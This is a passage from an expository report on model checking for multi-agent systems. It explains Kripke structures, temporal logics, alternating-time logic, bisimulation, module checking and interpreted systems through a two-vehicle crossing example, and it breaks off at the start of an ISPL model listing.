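# Formal verification of multi-agent systems: what single transition systems miss and what multi-agent models add

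## What model checking is and what a transition system records

Formal verification uses mathematics to determine whether a computer system behaves as its designers require, and model checking is its most successful automatic method. An engineer writes a finite mathematical model of the system and states the requirement as a formula of logic. A program called a model checker then searches the model exhaustively and reports whether it satisfies the formula. Engineers check circuits, communication protocols and device drivers this way. They can also check multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous components, such as robots, vehicles or trading programs, act in the same environment. The kind of model they choose affects which requirements they can state and check. The oldest kinds treat the whole system as a single graph of states, and later kinds build on them.

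### The question a model checker answers

The system is a real thing, such as a chip, an operating system or two vehicles at a crossing. The model is a mathematical object that represents the system and omits nearly all of its detail. The requirement, or specification, is a condition on behaviour, such as "the vehicles never collide". *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), defines the problem as deciding whether M, s ⊨ f, where M is a finite structure, s is a state, f is a formula and ⊨ means "satisfies". The answer is about the model M, so if the engineer forgot that vehicles can skid, a "yes" from the checker is no evidence that they avoid collisions when they do.

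A "no" is often more useful than a "yes", because most checkers print a counterexample with it, a run of the model that breaks the requirement. Clarke remarks in his part of the lecture that "some people use model checking just for this feature". The early checker EMC did not produce counterexamples, and Michael Browne added them to another checker, MCB, in 1984.

Before model checking, researchers verified programs by proving them correct by hand. This work began in the 1960s, and even a short program might need a long proof. The researchers had in mind programs that start, finish, and are correct if they turn the right inputs into the right outputs. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, pointed out that an operating system should instead run indefinitely, and that halting is the abnormal case. It needs to keep certain properties true throughout (Pnueli's term is invariance)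 and ensure that certain events follow sooner or later (eventuality), as when a program requests a resource and the system grants it. To express both, Pnueli adapted tense logic, which philosophers had developed for reasoning about past and future. The paper also sketches a procedure for deciding whether eventualities hold in any system with finitely many states.

The general method came four years later. Clarke and Emerson (1981), in *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, described an algorithm that mechanically checks a finite-state concurrent program against a specification in temporal logic. They had already programmed an experimental version on a DEC 11/70 at Harvard. Queille and Sifakis, in France, independently proposed essentially the same method. By Emerson's account, the first reaction was mostly confusion. Logicians at the time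 studied satisfiability, which is whether a formula is true in some model, whereas the new algorithm checked whether a formula was true in one given model.

### States and arrows

Pnueli described a system by a set of states, a relation between each state and its possible successors, and an initial state. A Kripke structure, named after the logician Saul Kripke, adds a record of which facts are true in which state. Reniers and Willemse (2010), in *Folk Theorems on the Correspondence between State-Based and Event-Based Systems*, define it as a tuple ⟨S, AP, →, L⟩, where

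- S is a set of states;
- AP is a set of atomic propositions, the basic facts that are either true or false in a state;
- → ⊆ S × S is the transition relation, which must be total: every state has at least one successor;
- L : S → 2^AP is the labelling, which assigns to each state the set of propositions true in it.

In this example, two vehicles, a and b, are waiting at a crossing. Each may go or wait. If both go at once, they crash. If only one goes, it passes, and the other may then go safely. The propositions passedA, passedB and crash are enough to describe this. The model has five states and ten transitions, and the vehicles start in s0.

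| State | Situation | Propositions true in it | Possible next states, with a name for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | both waiting | none | s0 (idle), s1 (a crosses), s2 (b crosses), s4 (collide) |
| s1 | only a has passed | passedA | s1 (idle), s3 (b crosses) |
| s2 | only b has passed | passedB | s2 (idle), s3 (a crosses) |
| s3 | both have passed | passedA, passedB | s3 (idle) |
| s4 | crash | crash | s4 (idle) |

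Without the names in brackets, the table is a Kripke structure. Four arrows leave s0, two leave each of s1 and s2, and one leaves each of s3 and s4. The arrows from s3 and s4 lead back to the same state, which makes the relation total. Nothing more happens after a crash, but time still goes on. Totality is a convenience, and Reniers and Willemse note that their results do not depend on it. It makes every path through the model infinite, so runs that stop don't need a special clause.

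A path is a sequence of states in which each state is a possible successor of the one before. One path through the crossing is s0, s0, s1, s3, with s3 then repeating forever. On this path, both vehicles wait for one step, then a goes, then b. The trace of a path is the sequence of its states' labels. In this example, the first two labels are empty, the third contains only passedA, and all later labels contain both passedA and passedB.

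A state can have several successors, and the transition relation doesn't specify which comes next. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. In Pnueli's model of concurrent programs, several processors run side by side and one of them takes a step at each moment. Nondeterminism there represents the scheduler's choice of processor. In the crossing example, it represents what the two vehicles do.

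A labelled transition system records its information on the transitions between states. It is a tuple ⟨S, Act, →⟩, where Act is a set of action names and the transition relation → ⊆ S × (Act ∪ {τ}) × S is now a set of triples. A triple (s, α, t) means that the system can move from s to t by a step called α. The name τ marks a silent step, which no outside observer can notice. Restoring the bracketed names in the table and removing the column of propositions gives a labelled transition system with Act = {idle, a crosses, b crosses, collide}. The trace of the path above is now "idle, a crosses, b crosses, idle, idle…", a sequence of events, whereas the Kripke structure gave a sequence of situations. Each name in Act describes a step of the whole system, and the definition gives the name no internal structure.

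The choice between labelling actions and labelling states matters less than one might expect. *Action versus state based logics for transition systems* (De Nicola and Vaandrager, 1990) gives mappings in both directions and shows that a temporal logic about actions has essentially the same power as CTL\*, a standard logic about states. To turn a labelled transition system into a Kripke structure, one replaces every non-silent arrow with an extra state labelled with the action's name, which takes the crossing from five states to fifteen. To go the other way, one gives every state a twin and uses steps between the two to record which propositions are true, so the crossing would need ten states.

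Reniers and Willemse proved that such translations respect several standard notions of two states behaving alike. One is bisimilarity, which means that each state can match the other's moves step by step, indefinitely. Translating a system there and back, however, produces a larger system that is not comparable with the original. They added two further translations to fix this, so that an engineer can shrink a model with tools made for the other format. Most of the logic that follows uses Kripke structures, mainly because its formulas are about facts, and Kripke structures record facts in states.

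### Temporal logic

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic (not ¬, and ∧, or ∨, if-then →) with four basic operators for time. In the table below, λ is a path and λ[i] is its state at position i, counting from 0.

| Formula | Reading | When λ satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| X f | next | f holds at λ[1] |
| G f | always | f holds at λ[i] for every i ≥ 0 |
| F f | eventually | f holds at λ[i] for some i ≥ 0 |
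| f U g | until | g holds at λ[i] for some i ≥ 0, and f holds at λ[j] for every j < i |

The present counts as part of the future, so F f is true if f is already true. When f is a temporal formula, "f holds at λ[i]" means that the path from position i onward satisfies f. Pnueli's 1977 system had only F and G. Adding X and U gives what is now called linear temporal logic, or LTL.

An LTL formula describes a single path, but a model usually contains many, so by convention a state satisfies an LTL formula when every path starting there does. The classic example is mutual exclusion, the problem of keeping two processes from using the same resource at once. If C1 and C2 mean that process 1 and process 2 are in their critical sections (the code that uses the resource), then G ¬(C1 ∧ C2) requires that they are never both in their critical sections at the same time.

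Under the "every path" convention, a formula and its negation can both fail in the same state. *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, 2015) illustrates this with two robots and a carriage. At the crossing, F crash fails in s0 because some paths never reach a crash, and its negation, G ¬crash, fails because one path does.

Computation tree logic, CTL, makes the quantification over paths part of the formula. Every temporal operator comes with a letter in front of it, A for "on all paths from here" or E for "on at least one path from here". This gives pairs such as AG, EF, AF and EG. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986), in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, build everything from "next" and "until". Their clause for the universal "until" runs as follows:

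s0 ⊨ A[f U g] if and only if, for every path s0, s1, s2, …, there is an i ≥ 0 such that si ⊨ g and sj ⊨ f for all j with 0 ≤ j < i.

The clause for E[f U g] is the same, with "some path" in place of "every path". The remaining operators are abbreviations. EF f stands for E[true U f], AF f for A[true U f], and AG f for ¬EF ¬f, since f holds everywhere along all paths exactly when no path leads to a state where f fails.

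CTL can express some properties that no LTL formula can. One example, from the 2009 lecture by Clarke and colleagues, is AG EF start. It means that from every state the system can reach, some path leads back to the start, so the system can always be restarted. Jamroga gives another example, from a scenario with rescue robots in a burning house. LTL can express "Everybody will eventually be safe" but not "Everybody may eventually be safe, if everything goes fine", because the second is about one possible future among others.

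CTL also has limits. For example, it cannot restrict a requirement to fair runs, in which no process waits forever for its turn. CTL\*, which lets path quantifiers and temporal operators mix freely, contains both LTL and CTL.

### Checking the crossing

The first requirement is that no crash ever happens, written AG ¬crash. This is the negation of EF crash, so the simplest way to check it is to find all the states from which a crash is possible and see whether s0 is one of them. The search works backwards from the crash states, using the rule that EF f holds in a state if f holds there or if EF f holds in one of its successors.

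The computation starts with the set of states in which crash is true, which contains only s4. It then adds every state with an arrow into that set, which brings in s0. The only arrow into s0 comes from s0 itself, so the set stops growing and the computation ends. EF crash holds in s0 and s4. AG ¬crash holds in s1, s2 and s3, so a crash is no longer possible once either vehicle has passed. The vehicles start in s0, so the requirement fails. The shortest counterexample is the run in which both vehicles go at the first step, moving from s0 to s4 and staying there for ever.

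The second requirement is "both may eventually pass", EF(passedA ∧ passedB). The same backward search starts from s3, adds s1 and s2 in the first round, and adds s0 in the second, so the formula holds in s0. The paths s0, s1, s3 and s0, s2, s3 are both witnesses. The search never reaches s4, because its only arrow leads back to itself.

An engineer with only an LTL checker could still show that both vehicles can get across by checking G ¬(passedA ∧ passedB), the requirement that they never both do. The checker would refute this requirement by producing a path on which both get across. This method works because the question is about a single path from the initial state. It does not work for AG EF(passedA ∧ passedB), the property that both may still pass whatever has happened so far. That property is false at the crossing because no path leads out of the crash.

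The "may" in the second requirement matters. AF(passedA ∧ passedB), under which both vehicles must eventually pass, fails in s0 because the vehicles can crash or wait for ever. It fails even in s1, where b has a clear road, because the model still allows b to wait at every step. Model checkers often have to deal with idle runs like these, and Clarke, Emerson and Sistla did so by restricting A and E to fair paths. The engineer lists some sets of states, and a path is fair if it visits each listed set infinitely often. If the only set listed for the crossing is {s3, s4}, this excludes the paths of endless waiting, and AF(passedA ∧ passedB) becomes true in s1 and s2. It stays false in s0, where a crash is still possible.

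The same paper contains an example similar to the crossing, a state graph for two processes that share a resource. Each process is in a noncritical, trying or critical region of its code. EF(C1 ∧ C2) is false in the initial state, so the two processes are never in their critical regions at the same time, and a process that starts trying always enters its critical region eventually. Each transition in this graph is a step by exactly one process. At the crossing, both vehicles can move in the same step, which is why there is a transition from s0 to s4.

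Five states are few enough to check by hand, but real systems have far more because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. This problem is called state explosion.

### Agents, and two families of model

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Jamroga lists features that people commonly ascribe to agents, among them autonomy, reacting to changes, pursuing goals, dealing with others and intelligence, but sets them all aside as secondary, which leaves only that an agent acts. In this report, an agent is a component of a system that, at each moment, takes one of the actions open to it, and a multi-agent system is several such components in the same environment. An agent in this sense need not be intelligent. Vehicles a and b are agents because each of them goes or waits.

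Classical artificial intelligence uses a slightly fuller model, a function that maps the sequence of everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action. Game theorists call such a function a strategy.

*VITAMIN* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024), which describes a tool for verifying multi-agent systems, divides system models into monolithic and multi-agent models. Monolithic models, such as Kripke structures and labelled transition systems, are standard for software and hardware. They represent the whole system as one process, and people commonly use them to describe centralised systems. Multi-agent models represent the agents separately. Ferrando and Malvone name two, the concurrent game structure and the interpreted system. In a concurrent game structure, the actions of all the agents together determine the next state. An engineer builds an interpreted system from a description of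 each agent's local states and permitted actions.

The tool classifies logics independently of models, so that users can pair different logics with different models. The temporal logics include LTL and CTL, and the newer strategic logics describe what agents can bring about.

"Monolithic" describes the model, and a system with many agents can have a monolithic model. In the table of the crossing, for example, the system has two agents, and the model is one graph with one transition relation.

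## Deciding whether one transition system is enough

Ferrando and Malvone object that monolithic models usually ignore autonomous entities and cannot properly describe independent and rational behaviour. The part about independence is a mathematical claim. If two systems have the same Kripke structure but differ in what their agents can bring about, every formula about Kripke structures has the same truth value in both, so no checker that works on Kripke structures can distinguish them. Three states are enough to build such systems. How much this matters is less clear, because engineers have several ways to recover the missing information while still using ordinary transition systems.

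### Closed and open systems

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) give the standard statement of the problem in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*. They call a system closed if its own state completely determines its behaviour, and open if its behaviour also depends on what its environment does. Vehicle a at the crossing is an open system, since going is safe for a only if b waits. The two vehicles together, with nobody else on the road, form a closed system.

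A closed system can be nondeterministic, but in an open system the nondeterminism has two sources. The system makes some of the choices (internal choices) and the environment makes the others (external choices). A Kripke structure shows both as arrows leaving a state and doesn't distinguish between them. An engineer can use CTL to ask whether all runs have some property (A) or whether at least one run does (E). Alur and colleagues also treat the system and its environment as players in a game, and ask whether the system can make its internal choices so that the property holds whatever external choices the environment makes.

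Their logic, alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), can express it. ATL replaces CTL's path quantifiers with ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ f means that the agents in the set C, called a coalition, can together force f whatever the other agents do. CTL's quantifiers, E and A, are the extreme cases. E corresponds to the coalition of all agents, which can force f exactly when some run satisfies f, and A corresponds to the empty coalition, which can force f exactly when every run satisfies it. Ten agents form 1,024 coalitions, and CTL covers two of them. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) gives an example between these extremes, in which two processes in a larger system cooperate to keep it out of a failure state. CTL\* can express only whether all the processes together can do this.

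Alur and colleagues found the same gap in a real verification project. In a multiprocessor, each processor keeps its own copies of memory cells, and a cache-coherence protocol keeps the copies consistent. McMillan had used the model checker SMV to verify such a protocol for a machine called Gigamax. One requirement was that no processor a should ever be permanently blocked from a memory cell. The specification expressed it in CTL as

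AG(EF read ∧ EF write).

This means that, whatever has happened so far, a reads the cell on some future path and writes to it on some future path. Now imagine a protocol that lets another processor hold the cell for as long as it likes. Processor a might wait for ever, but the formula is still true, because the other processor could release the cell and EF needs only one path. Alur and colleagues call this "collaborative possibility". The requirement that the engineers had in mind was closer to

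AG(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write),

which guarantees a its access no matter what the other processors do ("adversarial possibility"). The criticism is aimed at the formula, and Gigamax itself may have been fine. But rewriting the formula is not enough to fix the problem, because ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ has no meaning in a model that does not record which choices belong to a.

The distinction also affects whether a result about one component still holds when others join it. A component that satisfies EF f on its own may be part of a larger system that does not, because the other components may never do what the path to f requires. If the component satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F f, the larger system does too, because a can force f whatever its environment does.

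### Three games with one graph

Three small games show that no CTL formula can express what agent a can force. In each game, agents a and b begin in a state called start, and each simultaneously chooses 0 or 1. Their two choices form a joint action, which determines whether the next state is goal or bad. The system then stays in that state forever.

| Joint action (a's choice, b's choice) | a's game | b's game | Matching game |
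|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | bad | bad | goal |
| (0, 1) | bad | goal | bad |
| (1, 0) | goal | bad | bad |
| (1, 1) | goal | goal | goal |

In a's game only a's choice matters, in b's game only b's choice matters, and in the matching game the agents reach the goal if they choose the same number.

The Kripke structure of a game keeps the arrows and omits the joint actions. In all three games, start has an arrow to goal and an arrow to bad, and goal and bad each have an arrow back to themselves. The labelling is also the same if the only proposition is "goal", true in the state of that name. The truth of a CTL formula depends only on the states, the arrows and the labelling, so every CTL formula has the same truth value at start in all three games. For example, EF goal is true and AF goal is false in each. The same holds for LTL, CTL\* and any other logic defined on Kripke structures.

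In a's game, a can choose 1 and reach the goal whatever b does, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F goal is true. The formula is false in b's game, where b can choose 0, and in the matching game, where b might choose a different number from a. No CTL formula is true in a's game and false in the other two, so none is equivalent to ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F goal.

The crossing has the same problem. Vehicle a can prevent a crash by waiting. If b is instead a remote operator who drives both vehicles, and a is only a passenger, then a can no longer prevent a crash. The graph stays the same, so AG ¬crash is still false and EF crash is still true.

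*Alternating Refinement Relations* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 1998) gives a similar example with two processes, a and b, which control the variables x and y respectively. Both variables start as false. Each process may change its own variable to true, and the variable then stays true. In a variant of the system, b controls both variables while both are false. The two processes can produce the same joint behaviour in either system, but b has more power in the variant and a has less.

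### Bisimulation and what it preserves

Computer scientists usually decide whether two transition systems behave alike by looking for a bisimulation. For Kripke structures, this is a relation R between the states of one and the states of the other such that, whenever s R t,

- the same propositions are true in s and t;
- for every successor s′ of s, there is a successor t′ of t with s′ R t′;
- for every successor t′ of t, there is a successor s′ of s with s′ R t′.

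Two structures are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates their initial states. Bisimilar structures satisfy the same CTL formulas. If a bisimulation relates states s and t, each step of a path from s can be matched by a step from t's side, so every path from s has a corresponding path from t with the same labels in the same order. The same holds in reverse, so some path from s satisfies p U q exactly when some path from t does. Induction on the length of the formula extends the argument to nested operators. Model checkers rely on this result when they replace a large model with a smaller bisimilar one.

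The three games have identical Kripke structures, so they are bisimilar, and bisimulation therefore does not preserve ability. It matches steps of the whole system and ignores how the agents' choices combined to produce each step. *Alternating Refinement Relations* introduces a stricter relation, alternating bisimulation, which takes the choices one at a time. In terms of actions, and for a coalition C, related states must again have the same labels, but the condition on successors becomes:

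for every choice that C can make at s, there is a choice that C can make at t such that, for every reply by the other agents at t, there is a reply by the other agents at s that leads to related states.

The same must hold with s and t exchanged.

When C contains only a, the relation distinguishes a's game from the matching game. In a's game, a can choose 1, and every reply by b then leads to goal. The condition requires a to have a choice in the matching game that does as well. But there b can reply to 0 with 1 and to 1 with 0, and both replies lead to bad. No reply to 1 in a's game leads to a state with the same label as bad, so the condition fails.

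Two systems are alternating bisimilar for a coalition C exactly when they agree on every ATL formula whose quantifiers mention only C or the set of all agents outside C. A program can check this relation in polynomial time. When a system has only one agent, alternating bisimulation is ordinary bisimulation, and in this sense a Kripke structure is a one-player game. One must repeat the comparison for each coalition, however. Alur, Henzinger, Kupferman and Vardi show that a second system may preserve everything each of two agents could do alone in the first, but not everything they could do together.

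Their paper uses alternating transition systems, in which each agent chooses a set of possible next states and the system moves to the one state common to all the chosen sets. In a concurrent game structure, the agents' joint actions determine the next state. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* proves that every model of either kind has an equivalent (alternating bisimilar) model of the other kind, so the results about ability carry over.

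Bisimilar systems can differ in whether they have a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2018) compares two games with three players. Player 1 wants a proposition p to become true at some point, player 2 wants the same for q, and player 3 wants neither ever to become true. One game has two separate states from which play can continue in exactly the same ways, and the other game merges them into one. The games are bisimilar, even under a strict definition that requires matching steps to have the same joint action, but only the game with the separate states has a Nash equilibrium.

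The problem comes from the usual definition of a strategy as a function from the sequence of states so far to an action. While the two copies are separate, players can respond differently depending on which copy play passed through. An equilibrium can depend on this difference, because it may be all that deters a player from deviating. Merging the copies removes these strategies and can therefore remove the equilibrium. Bisimilar games have the same sequences of joint actions and the same traces, but they may have different sequences of states. Gutierrez and colleagues give three other definitions of a strategy under which equilibria survive. Under the usual definition, they survive only in special cases, including some two-player games.

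Merging identical parts of a graph is perhaps the simplest optimisation, and according to Gutierrez and colleagues virtually every model checker does it. But it is not sound in general for a tool that searches for equilibria.

### Keeping track of choices in an ordinary model

The three games show that a Kripke structure doesn't record who chose. But a labelled transition system has labels on its arrows, and an engineer can use joint actions as the labels. At s0 in the crossing, "idle", "a crosses", "b crosses" and "collide" then become (wait, wait), (go, wait), (wait, go) and (go, go). The three games also now differ, since the arrow labelled (1, 0) leads to goal in a's game and to bad in the others. *On Module Checking and Strategies* (Jamroga and Murano, 2014) describes concurrent game structures this way, as transition systems whose labels are tuples containing one action from each agent.

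Ferrando and Malvone's complaint is therefore fair to Kripke structures but only partly fair to labelled transition systems. For the latter, it holds if the labels are plain names, as in the standard definition. To turn such a system into a game, the engineer must specify which part of each label belongs to which agent. Every combination of actions open to the agents must also lead to exactly one next state, a condition that is easy to break by accident. An engineer who omits the arrow for (go, go), perhaps because traffic law forbids it, has built a model in which a can stop b from going by choosing to go in the same step.

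Several modelling languages avoid the problem by separating internal from external choices. Alur and colleagues mention CSP (Hoare's language for communicating processes), Lynch's I/O automata, and Alur and Henzinger's reactive modules. A description in one of these languages already records who makes each choice, but a tool that translates it into a Kripke structure discards that information.

Concurrency researchers also met a related problem in refinement, which means showing that an implementation does nothing its specification forbids. Under the traditional definitions, a component can pass by refusing inputs it should handle, which restricts its environment. *Alternating Refinement Relations* recounts how researchers responded with stricter relations, such as ready simulation and failures containment. These work, but the component's model must then allow for everything the environment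 might do and include any assumptions about the environment's behaviour. Modelling the environment as a separate agent keeps those assumptions out of the component's model.

### Putting the game into the question

An engineer can also leave the graph almost unchanged and ask a harder question about it, as Ramadge and Wonham did in 1989 with supervisory control. The engineer divides the transitions of a finite-state machine into controllable and uncontrollable ones and lists the safe states. The engineer then looks for a controller that decides which controllable transitions to take and always keeps the machine in a safe state, whatever uncontrollable transitions occur. In ATL, this amounts to checking ⟨⟨control⟩⟩G safe.

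The crossing does not fit this scheme well, because the vehicles move at the same time. Suppose the controller drives vehicle a. If the engineer marks the arrow from s0 to the crash as uncontrollable, no controller can guarantee safety, which is wrong because a can wait. If the engineer marks it as controllable, the controller can rule out the crash while still allowing the arrow on which a crosses alone. That is also wrong, because once a goes, b's move determines which of the two happens.

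The remedy is to split the step in two. Vehicle a first commits to going or waiting, which is controllable, and then b responds, which is not. This adds some states and gives correct answers about a, but incorrect ones about b, which now moves after a has chosen and can cross without risk whenever a waits. In the matching game, the same split lets b force the goal, which it could not do before. An engineer who wants to know about both agents therefore needs two models, and with more agents, one for each coalition of interest.

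*Module checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 2001) divides the states of a graph, rather than its transitions, between the system and its environment. The graph is called a module. In a system state, all successors remain possible. In an environment state, the environment may rule out any successors as long as at least one remains, and it may choose differently each time the system reaches that state. Each series of choices prunes the tree of possible runs. The module satisfies a CTL formula if the formula is true in the full tree and in every pruned tree. Ordinary model checking considers only the full tree.

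Jamroga and Murano illustrate this with a cash machine. From its start state, the machine can stay where it is or move to a state in which the customer chooses to deposit money, withdraw money or check the balance. Ordinary model checking confirms EF put, meaning that a deposit is possible. Under module checking the formula fails, because there might be an endless queue of customers who don't want to deposit anything. Its negation, ¬EF put, also fails, because other queues contain customers who deposit money.

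Moving from model checking to module checking makes no difference for LTL. An LTL formula must hold on every run, and pruning only removes runs, so a module that passes the ordinary check also passes the new one. For CTL, model checking takes polynomial time, whereas module checking is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes time exponential in the size of the problem in the worst case. For CTL\*, the complexity rises from PSPACE-complete to 2EXPTIME-complete, which is doubly exponential time.

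These are worst cases. Kupferman and colleagues also report that for the properties engineers use most (universal ones, "possibly" and "always possibly"), existing tools already give the right answer or need only a small adjustment. EF put shows what the adjustment must be. The usual backward search adds a state as soon as one of its successors is in the set. It should add an environment state only when all the successors are in the set, since the environment may allow only one of them. In the cash machine, the state where the customer chooses also leads to withdrawing and to checking the balance, so the adjusted search never gets further back than the deposit.

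### Module checking compared with ATL

Jamroga and Murano proved that module checking for CTL can express properties that neither ATL nor ATL\*, which extends ATL as CTL\* extends CTL, can express. Researchers had long assumed that module checking was a special case of ATL model checking, with the environment as one of the players. Jamroga and Murano noticed that this assumption did not fit the complexity results, since module checking is exponentially harder than ATL model checking, which takes polynomial time in the size of the game structure.

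The proof uses the formula AX EX p ∨ AX EX ¬p and two modules. In one module, the system first moves to either of two intermediate states, and from each of them the environment can allow a next state where p is true, one where p is false, or both. The environment can make both halves of the formula false by allowing only p after one intermediate state and only ¬p after the other. The other module has a single intermediate state, so one half of the formula is true whatever the environment allows there. As with Nash equilibria, the difference comes from duplicating a state. Module checking distinguishes the two modules, but they satisfy exactly the same ATL\* formulas.

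Jamroga and Murano trace the difference to two features of the environment's choices in module checking. First, the choices are irrevocable, because they prune the tree before the formula is evaluated. In ATL, an inner formula refers to the original, unpruned system. The formula ⟨⟨os⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F print, for instance, requires that process a be able to print even if the operating system later does its best to prevent it, although the formula seems to mean that the operating system can keep the printer available to a. Second, the choices are nondeterministic, because the environment can leave several successors open, whereas an ATL strategy always picks one action. When Jamroga and Murano added both features to ATL\*, a simple fragment of the resulting logic matched CTL\* module checking exactly.

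*Module checking of pushdown multi-agent systems* (2020) reports that CTL module checking and ATL model checking are incomparable in expressive power, meaning each can express requirements that the other can't. Jamroga and Murano's *Module Checking of Strategic Ability* combines the two by extending module checking to ATL requirements, which makes it strictly more expressive than either. *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* (2017) finds that ATL module checking has the same complexity as CTL module checking, while ATL\* module checking is 3EXPTIME-complete, one exponential worse than for CTL\*.

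Jamroga and Murano suspect that the old assumption held back tools for module checking, because researchers expected ATL checkers to do the same job.

### Translating knowledge

Ordinary checkers can also handle some requirements about what agents know. On the usual definition, an agent knows a fact if it is true in every state the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. "Cannot distinguish" is a relation between states, just as "can come next" is, so an engineer can add it to the graph as a second set of arrows labelled with the agent's name. "Agent a knows f" then means that f is true at the end of every arrow labelled a from the present state, provided that these arrows lead only to states the system can reach.

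In *Automatic Verification of Knowledge and Time with NuSMV*, Raimondi, Lomuscio and Pecheur reduced a logic of time and knowledge to ARCTL, a version of CTL with action labels, and checked the result with an extension of NuSMV, an existing model checker for ordinary temporal logic. They tried it on the dining cryptographers, a protocol that lets a group of diners find out whether one of them paid the bill without learning who it was. Reusing NuSMV was appealing because Raimondi's earlier dedicated checker had a modelling language that the slides *Symbolic Model Checking of Logics with Actions* describe as "very rudimentary". In *A Lazy Approach to Temporal Epistemic Logic Model Checking*, Cimatti, Gario and Tonetta work on a related logic that describes what an observer can infer about a system, with uses in security and fault diagnosis.

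The engineer still has to supply the second set of arrows, because the crossing's five states and ten transitions don't determine whether a can see b, so no translation can derive it from them. Ability is harder to translate than knowledge because ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X f combines "a has a choice" with "for every choice by b" in a single step. Expressing that in CTL requires intermediate states, similar to those that supervisory control needs at the crossing.

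### A test for requirements

The three games suggest a test that an engineer can apply before choosing a model. The engineer keeps all the states and arrows fixed and asks whether changing who makes the choices, what the agents can see, or what they want could change whether the requirement holds. If none of these changes could, the requirement concerns only the possible runs, and one transition system is enough.

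| Requirement | What could change the answer | What the model must include |
|---|---|---|
| No crash ever happens | only the states and arrows | a Kripke structure |
| Both vehicles may eventually pass | only the states and arrows | a Kripke structure |
| A crash happens only if both vehicles choose to go | who took which action | joint actions as labels |
| Vehicle a goes only if it knows that b has passed | what a can see | which states a can tell apart |
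| Vehicle a can avoid a crash whatever b does | who controls which choices | a game, or a split model made for a |
| No crash happens if each vehicle pursues its own goal | what the vehicles want | a game, with a goal for each vehicle |

Requirements with the word "can" need the most care. "Processor a can read the cell" might mean that some run contains a read, or that processor a can force one. The first meaning is weaker, and the Gigamax specification shows how easily an engineer can write that version.

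Even a requirement about what agents are able to do may not need a game model. Let f be a condition on single runs, such as G ¬crash. If every run satisfies f, any coalition can force it, and if no run does, no coalition can. The engineer can therefore check A f and E f on the ordinary graph first, and build a richer model only if A f is false and E f is true. If A f is true, the engineer doesn't need to model the agents' goals either, because the runs that rational agents produce also satisfy f. In state s1 of the crossing, where a has already passed, AG ¬crash is true, so checking for crashes needs no richer model. In s0, AG ¬crash is false but EG ¬crash is true, because both vehicles could wait forever, so the engineer needs to know who makes each choice.

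## Describing each agent by what it sees and may do

The graph of the crossing leaves out who makes each choice and what each vehicle can see. An engineer can add both by describing each vehicle separately and having a program compute the graph from the descriptions. Computer scientists call a model built this way an interpreted system.

The idea comes from distributed computing, where protocol designers have long reasoned informally about what processors know. For example, a designer might argue that a sender who receives an acknowledgement knows the packet has arrived and can therefore discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, observed that formal correctness proofs nevertheless did not mention knowledge, and they gave these informal arguments an exact meaning. According to Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model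 Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, Parikh and Ramanujam, and also Rosenschein, independently arrived at the same kind of model. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi later made it popular.

Logicians had modelled knowledge since the 1960s with Kripke structures, which use a stipulated relation to link the states an agent cannot tell apart. In an interpreted system, that relation follows from the descriptions of the agents. According to Jamroga, the usual argument for this approach is that starting from the agents' own states makes it clearer how to build the model.

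### The parts and how they combine

The definition below is the one behind MCMAS, an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems. Its manual, Imperial College London's *MCMAS v1.2.2*, describes each agent i by four things:

- Lᵢ, a finite set of local states. A local state is everything the agent has to go on at a given moment.
- Actᵢ, a finite set of actions.
- Pᵢ : Lᵢ → 2^Actᵢ, the protocol, which gives the actions that the agent may take in each local state.
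- tᵢ : Lᵢ × Act₁ × … × Actₙ × Act_E → Lᵢ, the local transition function, which gives the agent's next local state from its present one and the actions of all the agents.

The last two parts of the system are a set I of initial states and a labelling V, which specifies the facts true in each state. A "protocol" here is a rule for which actions an agent may take in each local state, not a communication protocol. If it allows several actions in a local state, the model doesn't specify which one the agent takes. A protocol that allows exactly one action in every local state is the same mathematical object as a strategy, as Lomuscio and Raimondi point out in *Model Checking Knowledge, Strategies, and Games in Multi-Agent Systems* (2006).

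The E in Act_E stands for the environment, an extra agent that represents whatever the others share, such as a road or a communication channel. Like any other agent, it has local states, actions, a protocol and a transition function. The engineer can make parts of its local state visible to particular agents, and those parts then count as part of those agents' local states. The engineer can also omit the environment if the model doesn't need one.

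A global state g is a list of local states, one for each agent, and lᵢ(g) is agent i's entry in the list. In each step, every agent takes an action that its protocol allows, and these actions form a joint action α. The local transition functions then apply all at once, so α leads from g to g′ exactly when

tᵢ(lᵢ(g), α) = lᵢ(g′) for every agent i.

A program builds the global model by starting from the initial states, adding every state that an allowed joint action leads to, and repeating until no new states appear. The result is a transition system whose transitions are labelled with joint actions, and it usually contains only some of the possible combinations of local states.

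### The crossing as an interpreted system

Each vehicle has three local states (waiting, passed and crashed) and two actions (go and wait). A waiting vehicle may take either action, but one that has passed or crashed may only wait. The rules for passing and crashing are the same as before.

Two vehicles with three local states each have nine combinations of states, five of which are reachable. From (waiting, waiting), the four joint actions lead back to (waiting, waiting) or to (passed, waiting), (waiting, passed) and (crashed, crashed). The two states in which only one vehicle has passed can lead to (passed, passed). These five states are s0 to s4 of the original graph, with the same ten transitions. The other four combinations contain exactly one crashed vehicle, which is impossible here because a crash always involves both.

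MCMAS reads models in a language called ISPL (Interpreted Systems Programming Language), whose sections follow the definition closely. The crossing looks like this:

```
Agent VehicleA
  Vars:
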